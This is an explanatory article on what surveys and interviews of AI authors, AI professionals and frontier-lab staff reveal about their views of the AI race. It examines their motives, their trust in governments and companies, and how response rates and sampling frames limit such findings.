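# What surveys show about how AI researchers and lab staff see the AI race, and what motivates them

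## What the surveys try to measure

Since 2016, researchers have asked the people who build artificial intelligence what they expect from it, whom they trust with it and what work they are willing to do. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a questionnaire for researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The research project AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 results. Other groups have surveyed researchers and engineers about AI governance and military work. A few have interviewed staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

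Many readers now want these studies to explain why AI moves so fast, including whether the people who build it hurry because of China, commercial rivals, their scientific standing, or some other reason. Most of the studies were designed to answer other questions.

What drives the race matters for policy. A rule that binds every American company might slow them all without hurting any one of them much if the main driver is commercial rivalry, but it could make the people it binds more anxious if the main driver is fear of China. A researcher who mainly wants to be first with a result might care little about commercial rivalry or China.

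### Five things that are easy to confuse

Judith, an invented engineer, trains models at a frontier lab. She believes the labs are racing one another, and she wishes they would all go slower. She took the job because no university could give her enough computing power for the experiments she wanted to run. Someone who heard only her first answer might take her for a racer, or for a critic of her own employer if they heard only the second. Her reason for taking the job is unrelated to either. Her answers don't contradict one another, because they answer different questions. She still hasn't said whether she cares who wins or whether she feels pressure from rivals, which are separate questions too.

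A race perception is the belief that firms or countries are competing to reach advanced AI first. A person can hold this belief without wanting the race or wanting to win it. People can also talk about a race without much believing in one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the tech industry has used the story of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. By its account, some people who tell that story sincerely believe it, while others want government contracts or investment returns. Public talk of a race is therefore weak evidence of what speakers believe, and even weaker evidence of what motivates them.

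Thinking that it matters who wins is a judgement about consequences. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, from the US research organisation RAND, reports that members of the American public rated the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). A high rating could reflect either competition with China or the promise of the technology itself, so RAND then had to work out which lay behind the ratings. For AI researchers, the closest question is about trust. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked them to suppose that various companies, governments and international bodies could strongly shape advanced AI, and to rate how far they trusted each to do so in the public's interest. Someone who trusts one company far more than another has a reason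 to care which develops advanced AI first, but may still think that there is no race or that neither company will succeed.

A separate question is how fast respondents would like AI to advance. The ESPAI survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, on a scale from much slower to much faster. It told them to "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally," which excludes the effects of one project slowing down while its rivals continue. A respondent can therefore choose "somewhat slower" and still oppose a pause by their own lab alone.

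Race pressure is the felt need to go faster, or take more risk, than one would choose without rivals. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build ways to slow development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They described a gap between the pace labs might choose together and the pace each must keep up when acting alone. A lab's speed is therefore poor evidence of what its staff want. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone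 to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him the week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, though the company had also paused parts of its frontier work the month before.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an economic model to define the same gap more exactly, as how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. Labs in the model hurry for two reasons. One is the contest, since speed improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. The other is that a catastrophe would hurt everyone, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger. With five labs, for example, each counts a fifth of the danger, so any private gain from speed looks five times as large relative to the risk as it should. In the model's baseline, removing the contest first closes more than ninety percent of the gap in the probability of catastrophe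 between racing and coordination. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including the order in which the two causes are removed and a racing speed that the modellers set by hand. The second cause is a problem for surveys, because staff at a lab that ignores most of the shared danger might truthfully report that no rival is pressing them even though their lab is going faster than a common rule would allow.

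Pressure also differs from a taste for risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between Safe and Unsafe development in a stylised race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own risk preferences or their position in the race. It found that falling behind drove people towards Unsafe development. A questionnaire that only measured how cautious people are in general would miss an effect like that, because the same person may choose differently when ahead and when behind.

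Someone may join a lab to help one country win, or to help the company they think most careful stay in front. They may also join for the pay, the colleagues or, like Judith, the computers. People with these different motives work in the same office to the same release dates, so working there doesn't show why someone joined. What people say about their choice of job also may not match what the choice implies.

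### Geopolitical, commercial and prestige motives

A geopolitical motive is the wish for one's own country, or a group of countries, to gain or keep an advantage over another. For example, in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic describes a future in which democracies hold a commanding lead over China, and urges policymakers to secure that lead by tightening controls on advanced computing power. This is the company's published position, which its engineers may or may not share. This question would detect the motive in a person: "If every other lab near the frontier were in your own country or an allied one, would you still want your lab to move this fast?" Someone who answers no has been hurrying at least partly because of a foreign rival.

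Commercial motives are a firm's interest in revenue, customers and investors, and an employee's interest in salary and shares. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes labs worth many billions of dollars offering ever-growing pay packages, and warns that fierce competition may distort how they weigh the costs and benefits of responsible development. The firm's motive and the employee's can differ, since an engineer on a fixed salary may feel his firm's need for revenue every week but gain nothing when it sells more. A survey could ask, "If your company's customers and investors had no rival to turn to, would you still want to release the next model on the same date?"

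A prestige motive is the wish for standing among one's peers, whether through a famous paper, a record score or a place on the first team to reach a milestone. The test is to ask about a case where only credit is at stake: "If another group announced your result a month before you, with no effect on your pay, your company's sales or your country's position, how much would you mind?"

No survey discussed here contains those three questions, and the existing studies offer rougher measures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate a risk called "competitive dynamics", which they defined as a race by AI developers or state-like actors for strategic or economic advantage. That definition suited their purpose of comparing 24 risks, but it combines companies with governments and power with profit, so the ratings don't show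 which kind of race an expert had in mind.

A survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, comes closest to separating the motives. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, asked what would attract people to AI projects funded by the US Department of Defense and what would put them off. The options included a growing threat from foreign adversaries (geopolitical), funding (loosely commercial) and, as a drawback, low-prestige work (prestige). Respondents could also choose interesting problems and access to unique resources, which fit none of the three motives.

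A questionnaire that lists only China, money and fame as motives would misclassify people with other motives. Resignation is one such motive. The writer Jasmine Sun, interviewed by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described a widespread sense among AI staff that somebody will build these systems whatever any one person does: "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." Someone who thinks this way may dread the outcome and want the race to slow, but stay in it anyway.

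### AI authors, AI professionals and frontier-lab staff

Three groups of people appear in these studies, and headlines tend to call all of them "AI researchers".

AI authors are people surveyed because they published at a leading conference or in a leading journal. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in the previous year at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. Zhang and colleagues used only NeurIPS and ICML. These lists include professors and doctoral students from many countries, as well as industry researchers who publish.

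CSET defined AI professionals in its survey as employees with AI skills at US AI companies. Aiken and colleagues used LinkedIn to find them by skill and employer in six metropolitan areas. Many such people work in engineering or data analysis and may never have written a conference paper or trained a frontier model.

Surveys about racing would ideally reach frontier-lab staff, but researchers have no public staff list to sample from. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) counted five companies as frontier labs: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven of their 25 interviewees worked at one of these companies, and four more had previously. Their definition excludes every Chinese developer, which matters for questions about competition with China.

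The groups overlap. A Google DeepMind scientist with a NeurIPS paper is both an AI author and a member of frontier-lab staff, and could also be in CSET's sample. But a finding about one group may not hold for another, most simply because their members have faced different decisions. A doctoral student who wants AI to slow down has probably never had to decide whether to ship a model before a rival does. Publishing habits matter too, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may give too little weight to industry researchers who work on products. A question about US–China competition also means something different to an engineer in Seattle than to an author who studied in Beijing and works in Zurich.

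Lab staff may also differ from professors partly because of who chooses to join the labs. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in advanced AI often leave academia for the labs, which would create a difference before anyone has felt pressure from a competitor. The workplace may then widen the gap. Interviewees said that scepticism earns respect at universities, while lab leaders encourage talk of machines that improve themselves. Some of the more sceptical interviewees added that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

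A large sample doesn't fix this. Suppose one in twenty respondents to a survey of AI authors works at a frontier lab. If all of them switched from wanting faster progress to wanting slower progress, the overall result would move by only five percentage points, and readers couldn't tell that every respondent from the labs had changed their mind.

### Surveys, interviews and expert panels

In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions and count the answers. This is the only method here that can estimate how common a view is in a population, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that people who reply resemble those who don't. Researchers can also compare groups, or people who saw different wordings of a question. Surveys are bad at showing what people mean by their answers. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for tech companies and governments to carefully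 manage a list of issues, including the risks from US–China competition over AI. A low rating might come from someone who sees no race, someone who sees one but thinks it harmless, or someone who thinks it dangerous but impossible to manage. Zhang and colleagues raise the last possibility themselves.

An interviewer can ask people to explain their answers, which captures reasoning that a tick-box question would miss. Field and colleagues talked with each participant for 40 to 60 minutes and could ask what evidence would change the person's mind about a prediction. One startup founder thought that labs would struggle to keep their best models secret because they must raise billions from investors every year and holding a model back is expensive.

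A drawback of interviews is that their numbers don't generalise beyond the people interviewed. Field and colleagues found their participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, and sought out people who disagreed. A count such as "twelve of 25" in such a study describes only those 25 people. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists regard the public rankings of language models, is based on eight interviews and does not claim to generalise. It can still show what a high rank means to a researcher, which anyone studying prestige needs to know before writing a survey question about it.

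For this reason, careful researchers often interview people before surveying them. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a study at Microsoft, began with 22 interviews about which qualities people valued in colleagues and in AI tools, then used surveys of 1,534 people to measure how important each quality was. Aiken and colleagues likewise held focus groups in San Francisco and Boston before they wrote their final questions.

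An expert panel consists of people chosen for what they know, who usually answer more than once. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which 272 experts anonymously gave ratings and reasons over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. This removes disagreements caused only by misread definitions and produces a more considered judgement than a single questionnaire can. But the panellists were chosen for expertise, so the result describes what informed people conclude after exchanging arguments, and it can't be taken as the opinion of the people who train the models.

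Other panels run for longer. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing group of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, so it can track how opinion changes as the technology does. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the spring 2026 wave, which included a question about the year in which AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The answers show how fast experts expect AI to advance, but not how fast they would like it to advance or whether any of them thinks a rival is close behind.

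## Whose opinions the surveys capture

Whose opinions a survey captures depends on who is invited and who replies. Researchers choose a list of people to invite from, called the sampling frame. In most of the surveys in the table below, more than eight in ten of the people invited never replied.

The respondent counts for ESPAI come from AI Impacts. For the 2024 round, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The table also includes a RAND survey of software engineers and a large survey of AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025.

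| Survey | When | Population | Recruitment | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Recent NeurIPS and ICML authors | Individual emails | 352 | Somewhat above 15% |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | Recent NeurIPS and ICML authors | Individual emails, reminders | 738 | About 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Recent authors at six venues | Individual emails, payment, reminders | 2,778 | 15% |
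| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six venues | 19,874 emails | 1,580 (of 2,052 replies) | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Conference author lists | 524 | — |
| CSET | March–May 2020 | AI professionals in six US cities | LinkedIn profiles, about 4,000 emails | 160 | 4% |
| RAND | 2020–21 | Software engineers | — | 1,178 | — |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Published 2025 | AI researchers | Similar to ESPAI | About 4,250 | 4% |

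The survey with the most respondents also has one of the lowest response rates, so its large sample may not be representative. AI Impacts calls its 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but by its own count, its 2023 round had more respondents (2,778).

### How ESPAI finds its respondents

Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, described the method in an AI Impacts *FAQ* she posted in October 2025. Her team starts from the papers published at the chosen venues, looks for an email address for every author, and writes individually to everyone it can find. The team doesn't pick out the people who seem most expert or recruit through friends passing on a link, either of which would let the organisers' own circle shape the sample.

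The invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team announces the survey in advance, pays people to take it ($50 in 2023), and sends many reminders. In 2022 Grace sent trial batches under different logos, and 8 or 9 percent of recipients replied, compared with about 17 percent after several reminders. Roughly half of that year's sample probably needed more than one email.

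Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. Most questions go to a randomly chosen 5 to 50 percent of respondents, so a question can have far fewer answers than the survey has respondents even if few people skipped it. In 2023, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a standard question answered it, and even the most-skipped question got answers from 90 percent. Because the selection is random, the people who see a question differ from the full sample only by chance.

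AI Impacts also recruits respondents anew for each round, which makes results harder to compare over time. Between 2022 and 2023 it went from two venues to six, and between 2023 and 2024 the response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent. If the average answer changes, researchers may have changed their minds, or different researchers may have replied. Grace and colleagues checked the effect of adding venues and found that authors from the four new ones held similar opinions to authors from the original two. A standing panel such as the Forecasting Research Institute's avoids the problem because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, it can follow how each individual's beliefs change, though it still includes only people who agreed to join.

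### How far the missing answers could move a result

Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ in their views from those who do not. Call the response rate r, the share of respondents who hold some view p₁, and the share of non-respondents who hold it p₂. The true share among everyone invited is then

p = r·p₁ + (1 − r)·p₂

The survey supplies r and p₁. By itself it says nothing about p₂, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

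In the CSET survey, 4 percent of the people invited replied. Aiken and colleagues found that 38 percent of respondents felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Department of Defense. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 1.5 percent, if none of the people who didn't reply felt that way, to about 97.5 percent, if all of them did.

Neither extreme is plausible, but the range between them shows how much a published percentage depends on an assumption about people who didn't reply. The width of the range is always 1 − r, where r is the response rate, which gives 96 percentage points for CSET, 90 for ESPAI in 2024 and 85 for ESPAI in 2023. ESPAI therefore does only slightly better than CSET on this worst-case test.

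The same formula gives the size of the error directly:

p₁ − p = (1 − r)(p₁ − p₂)

When few people answer a survey, the response rate matters less than whether the people who reply resemble the people who don't. Suppose support for some policy is ten points higher among respondents than among non-respondents. A survey with a 4 percent response rate would then overstate support by 9.6 points, and one with a 15 percent response rate would overstate it by 8.5. If the two groups differed by only two points, the error would be less than two points even at a 4 percent response rate.

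A survey can have a normal response rate and still have a badly skewed sample, but much of the argument about ESPAI has been about whether its 15 percent response rate is respectable. Grace cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton that found a median rate of 26 percent across 199 surveys, and an expected rate of around 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, ESPAI's rate looks normal, and the 4 percent that CSET and O'Donovan and colleagues achieved looks low.

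Collecting more answers at the same response rate wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from non-response either. About 140 people answered CSET's question about defence-funded work, so sampling error alone could put the 38 percent figure off by around eight points. With a hundred times as many respondents, that margin would shrink to under one point, but the range of results possible because of non-response would still be 96 points wide.

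A low response rate matters far less when the claim is only that some people hold a view. Thirty-eight percent of the 140 AI professionals, or about 53 people, felt positive about defence-funded work, whatever everyone else thought. That is enough to refute the claim that nobody in the industry will work on a military project. Grace defends ESPAI in a similar way, arguing that it disproves the common claim or assumption that no one who works in AI worries about human extinction. Headlines usually make stronger claims, about "most researchers" or "a third of researchers", and the reader needs some evidence about p₂ to support those.

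### Evidence about people who don't reply

Researchers can test whether a survey's topic affects who responds by varying the invitation. Engineers who dislike the military might delete an email about defence, so the survey would overstate support for defence work. In a pilot, Aiken and colleagues varied the description of the topic and found no discernible difference in response rate when they left out national defence and security. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few replies, a pilot can detect only a large effect. The response rate could also stay the same if the neutral wording gained some opponents of defence work and lost an equal number of enthusiasts.

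Aiken and colleagues also asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Only a few answered, and no single reason dominated.

Researchers can also compare respondents with the wider population on publicly available traits. San Francisco accounted for 32 percent of CSET's respondents and 39 percent of AI professionals in the six cities, while Washington accounted for 13 percent of respondents and 9 percent of professionals. In the other four cities, the two shares differed by no more than three percentage points. Respondents also resembled the wider group in employer size and type of work.

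A match like this is useful only if the trait predicts the answer, and here it mostly didn't. Aiken and colleagues found no significant difference in attitudes to defence work between the East and West Coasts, or between large and small employers. But respondents who had worked for an employer with defence contracts were more positive, as were those who knew the department well. Just over half of the respondents had worked for such an employer. If the true proportion among AI professionals is lower, the 38 percent is probably too high, and comparing cities wouldn't reveal the error. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that respondents and non-respondents may differ in attitudes they couldn't observe, and they call their results only a first step.

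A survey at Harvard suggests how large such differences can be when people know the topic and choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of ESPAI's extinction question to the audience at an event on the subject. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI authors ESPAI surveyed in 2023. The median was between 40 and 60 percent for the audience and 5 percent for the AI authors. Self-selection can't explain the whole gap, because the audience also included different kinds of people, answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and read a slightly different question. Still, people who choose to attend a talk about extinction are a poor guide to what AI authors think.

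The most convincing evidence would come from reluctant respondents. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating what difference that makes. The extra money would bring in people who would otherwise have ignored the survey, and if their answers matched everyone else's, it would be more reasonable to assume that p₂ is close to p₁. A similar comparison, between people who replied to the first email and people who needed several reminders, would cost almost nothing. Neither comparison includes people who would refuse no matter how much they were offered.

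### The dispute over ESPAI

ESPAI's critics usually question its best-known finding, that the median AI author gives at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. They suspect that worried researchers are more likely to take the survey. In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter raised the 15 percent response rate and doubted that everyone in such a broad group could be an expert. Another replied that the organisers had set out to survey people who publish in machine learning, and had stressed that few of these researchers had thought at length about AI's long-term effects. The second commenter didn't think the response rate seriously undermined the main conclusions.

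Grace uses the dropout figures to answer one version of the suspicion, which is that sceptics quit when they reach the questions about extinction. In 2023, 95 percent of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Even if the missing 5 percent were the least worried people in the sample, the true median would be at about the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5 percent. Grace estimates that only about 15 percent of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. They can see at most three pages, and extinction comes up only on the third.

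Grace's stronger reply uses an ESPAI question about how much respondents have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most, also gave a median of 5 percent. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought about it a great deal. So people who worry a lot about AI can't account for the median, even if they are more likely to respond.

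This reply works less well against the opposite suspicion, that people who find the whole subject silly refuse to take part, because those people don't appear in any subgroup of respondents. In 2024 AI Impacts offered non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they wanted, among other things, to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as advocacy for slowing AI. Grace calls this a tiny informal poll. Based on it, she allows that something like 10 percent of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks that unlikely.

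Even if the poll were right, the resulting bias would be modest. Non-respondents made up 85 percent of the people invited in 2023, so a tenth of them would be 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If none of these refusers held a given worried view, but half of the respondents and half of the other non-respondents did, the true share would be about 46 percent instead of 50. The weak point is the assumption that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. Grace herself points out that "don't have time" may conceal an opinion, since a more worried person might have found the time.

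AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for many non-respondents. Women responded at about 66 percent of the overall rate, and those who responded expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. But only about one in ten of those invited were women, which limits the effect on the results. If every woman held a certain view and no man did, the survey result would be 6.6 percent instead of 10. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia responded at 84 percent of the overall rate. They tended to expect advanced AI sooner and to give higher estimates of extinction risk, so the sample would have looked more worried if more of them had responded.

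Some people suspect instead that the organisers' ties to the AI safety community attract sympathetic respondents. In 2022 Grace tried various combinations of affiliations and logos in the invitations, including those of an institute known for its concern about extinction, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. She acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment, since she was trying to raise the response rate and also changed other parts of the invitation.

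Grace is defending her own survey, and she sometimes judges others more harshly than herself. She criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for apparently excluding 20 percent of their completed surveys, but AI Impacts set aside 472 of its 2,052 responses in 2024, or 23 percent. It did so for a good reason, since those people should never have been invited, but an exclusion rate alone is weak evidence of quality. On the main charge against her survey, her argument is stronger than her critics', because worried researchers could have produced the 5 percent median by themselves only if the pattern of refusals were very odd. Her evidence is less useful for telling whether 35 or 45 percent of authors hold a particular view.

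### Which replies help with questions about racing

The dispute is about extinction, and only some of Grace's replies apply to questions about competition between labs or countries. The dropout figures apply to ESPAI's question about how fast AI should advance, because it belongs to the same questionnaire. They would be a poor guide to a question such as "Has your employer cut safety testing to keep up with a rival?", because an engineer may be willing to guess what machines will do in 2047 but be barred by contract from discussing next month's release.

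The vague invitation also limits self-selection. The phrase "the future of AI progress" doesn't mention China, commercial rivalry or extinction, so people with strong feelings about any of these had no special reason to open the email or delete it. Most of CSET's respondents presumably knew that its survey concerned defence, so their feelings about defence may have affected whether they took part.

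The check on less engaged respondents shows that people who have thought little about advanced AI give the same median risk as everyone else, but that result doesn't carry over to views of the race. A study of views on US–China competition would have to ask respondents how much they had thought about that subject and compare the groups again. For race pressure, it isn't clear that the most engaged people should be set aside at all. Some of them may think about rival labs all day because they work at one, which makes them people the survey should include.

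The response rates by place of study can be applied to any topic, but how much they skew the results depends on how far the groups disagree. Suppose four in ten of the authors invited had studied in Asia. At the response rate AI Impacts measured, they would make up about 34 percent of the respondents. If 70 percent of them agreed with some statement about China, and 30 percent of everyone else did, the survey would show 43 percent agreement when the true figure was 46. In this example, even a 40-point disagreement produces an error of less than three points. A greater worry is that, within each group, people willing to answer a question about China may differ from those who aren't.

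### People the lists leave out

None of these checks cover people who were never invited. According to Portfolio, the 2024 ESPAI team thinks researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented in its sample, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws. The gap is unlikely to be random, since a scientist working on an unreleased model is less likely to have a recent paper than a colleague whose project the company is willing to discuss publicly. Someone who published at a university in 2023 and then moved to a lab could still be on the list, so the lab staff ESPAI reaches may include many recent arrivals.

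In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical than lab researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. A survey that underrepresents lab staff will therefore probably lean towards the academic view, at least on that subject.

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, people outside the labs will know less over time about how close the competitors are. They could still say how much a race worries them, but their opinions about who is ahead would become less reliable.

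CSET's survey could include engineers who had never published, because they needed only a LinkedIn profile to be on its list. But the survey ended in May 2020, before Anthropic existed, and 62 percent of its respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees. Its results therefore reflect opinion at big technology firms much more than at today's frontier labs.

These surveys also offer little evidence of how researchers working in China, such as engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba, see the contest with the United States. ESPAI invites authors wherever they live, so it can reach people in China who publish at the six venues. But the published checks group people by where they took their first degree, and "Asia" includes Bangalore and Tokyo as well as Beijing. Many people who studied in Beijing now work in California. CSET invited only people in American cities.

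Recent surveys come closer to capturing the views of lab staff but still fall short. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026 among 103 researchers who had written or contributed to AI papers. Cybernews also accepted preprints, papers posted online before peer review, so the poll could include lab employees who no longer submit to conferences. But if ten of the 103 worked at frontier labs, one person changing their mind would move the result for lab staff by ten percentage points.

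The lab employees' signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are solid evidence that many people at the labs want ways to slow AI if necessary, but they can't show what share of staff agree. A colleague who didn't sign may disagree, fear for her job, or never have seen the statement.

A research team could try CSET's method on lab employees. If it found 5,000 of them on LinkedIn and 4 percent replied, it would have 200 answers, with a margin of about seven points for sampling error and the same 96-point range from non-response. Confidentiality agreements might lower the response rate further, or lead people to answer only the harmless questions. A lab could probably persuade far more of its staff to take an internal survey, but an engineer who thought the lab reckless would have to trust its promise of anonymity.

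## How researchers see competition between the United States and China

In autumn 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed published AI researchers and found that they put very little trust in the Chinese government to shape AI for the public good. The same researchers rated competition between the United States and China as the least important of 13 AI issues for companies and governments to manage, which suggests that their distrust did not reflect enthusiasm for a race.

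### Whom researchers trust with advanced AI

Each respondent rated five randomly selected organisations as 0 ("no trust at all"), 1 ("not too much trust"), 2 ("a fair amount") or 3 ("a great deal of trust"). The table compares the average scores with those from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, who answered similar questions about their confidence in organisations to develop or manage AI.

| Organisation | AI authors | US public |
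|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations, such as AAAI | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| Intergovernmental research organisations, similar to CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | — |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | — |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | — |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Government of the country where they do research | 1.33 | — |
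| Apple | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| Military of the country where they do research | 0.83 | — |
| US military (researchers in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | — |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | — |
| Baidu | 0.50 | — |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | — |
| Chinese military (researchers in the US only) | 0.30 | — |

AAAI is a scientific society for AI, CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, and the Partnership on AI is a consortium of tech companies, academics and civil society groups. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are Chinese tech companies. Around 100 to 130 AI authors rated most of the organisations, so sampling error could move a score by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The scores for the US and Chinese militaries are less certain, because only about 60 people rated each.

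The widest gap between researchers and the public concerns the US military. The public gave it 1.56, the same score it gave university researchers and higher than it gave anyone else, while AI researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. The same researchers gave the US government 1.11, close to the public's 1.05, so a general dislike of the government explains only part of their low rating of the military.

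Nationality doesn't explain the company scores very well either. Facebook scored about the same as Alibaba and slightly below Tencent. The gap in trust between OpenAI and Facebook was 0.92 points, compared with 0.56 between the US and Chinese governments. If such gaps are a reason to care who develops advanced AI first, the average AI author in 2019 had more reason to care whether it was OpenAI or Facebook than whether it was the US or Chinese government. These company scores are old, from three years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had only just changed from a non-profit into a company with capped profits.

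Trust in the Chinese government also differed widely by where researchers took their first degree. Those educated in the United States gave it 0.14 and those educated in China gave it 1.30, although only 27 and 14 people answered. The two groups gave the US government similar scores, 1.08 and 1.00. Both trusted Western companies more than Chinese ones, by about 0.7 points among the American-educated and 0.3 among the Chinese-educated. The Chinese-educated group gave Microsoft 1.90, OpenAI 1.81 and Google 1.71, compared with 1.59 for Tencent.

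CSET's survey of AI professionals produced a similar ranking. Aiken and colleagues asked 75 of them how much they trusted eight organisations to develop AI in the public's best interests. More than three-quarters trusted academia and their own employer a fair amount or a great deal. The Chinese government came last, and most respondents didn't trust it at all. Respondents trusted intergovernmental organisations and the European Union more than the US government, the US military and US tech companies, each of which only a minority trusted.

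The result for US tech companies is odd because the respondents worked for such companies. They trusted their own firm but doubted the rest of the industry, perhaps because they knew their employer better or did not want to think badly of it. An engineer who feels this way has a reason to want her employer to beat its American competitors, whatever she thinks of China.

### Where US–China competition ranked among AI problems

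Zhang and colleagues' list of issues included "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI", which could cover weapons, trade or scientific leadership. The list didn't use the words "arms race". Each respondent again saw only five items and rated the importance of managing each over the next ten years, again from 0 to 3.

AI authors gave US–China competition the lowest importance score of any issue, at 1.77. The next lowest was bias in hiring, at 2.18, and the highest was bias in criminal justice, at 2.59. The American public gave US–China competition 2.52, but scored all 13 issues between 2.47 and 2.62, so they barely distinguished it from the others.

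The low score doesn't seem to come from a lack of interest in military dangers or international agreements. The same AI authors gave 2.47 to developing treaties against the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets without further human input. Doubts that companies and governments could manage the competition may explain part of the low score.

Industry researchers rated the issue lower than academics did (1.64 versus 1.82), even though their employers compete directly with Chinese firms. Only 40 people in industry rated it, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Still, the survey doesn't suggest that industry researchers in 2019 were preoccupied with China.

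Much has changed since then, including American export controls on the advanced chips that AI needs, and a researcher who was indifferent to the question in 2019 might not be now. Geopolitics has at least become a standard topic in the field. AAAI (2025) devoted a chapter to it in its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the panel had 24 experienced researchers and also drew on survey responses from 475 others. Geopolitics was one of 17 topics, which also included AI reasoning and hardware. The chapter shows that senior researchers think the subject deserves attention, but not whether they want a race, fear one or hope to prevent one.

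### Why distrust of Beijing is not support for racing

Suppose Judith, the invented engineer at a frontier lab, gives the Chinese government a 0. Before she concludes that her lab should hurry to stay ahead of China, she has to weigh what hurrying would gain against what it would risk. Hurrying is worthwhile, on this reasoning, only if

Δp × G > Δq × L

Δp is how much hurrying raises the chance that the United States develops advanced AI before China, and G is how much better she thinks that outcome would be. Δq is how much hurrying raises the chance of a catastrophe, and L is how bad the catastrophe would be. If hurrying adds five percentage points to the American chance of being first and one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, she should hurry only if she thinks a catastrophe would be less than five times as bad as losing to China.

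We can infer something about G from her rating of 0 for the Chinese government, but G also depends on what she thinks an American winner would do with the technology. We can't infer anything about the other three quantities from the rating. She may think China is so far behind that hurrying makes no difference, or that American haste is so dangerous that no lead could justify it.

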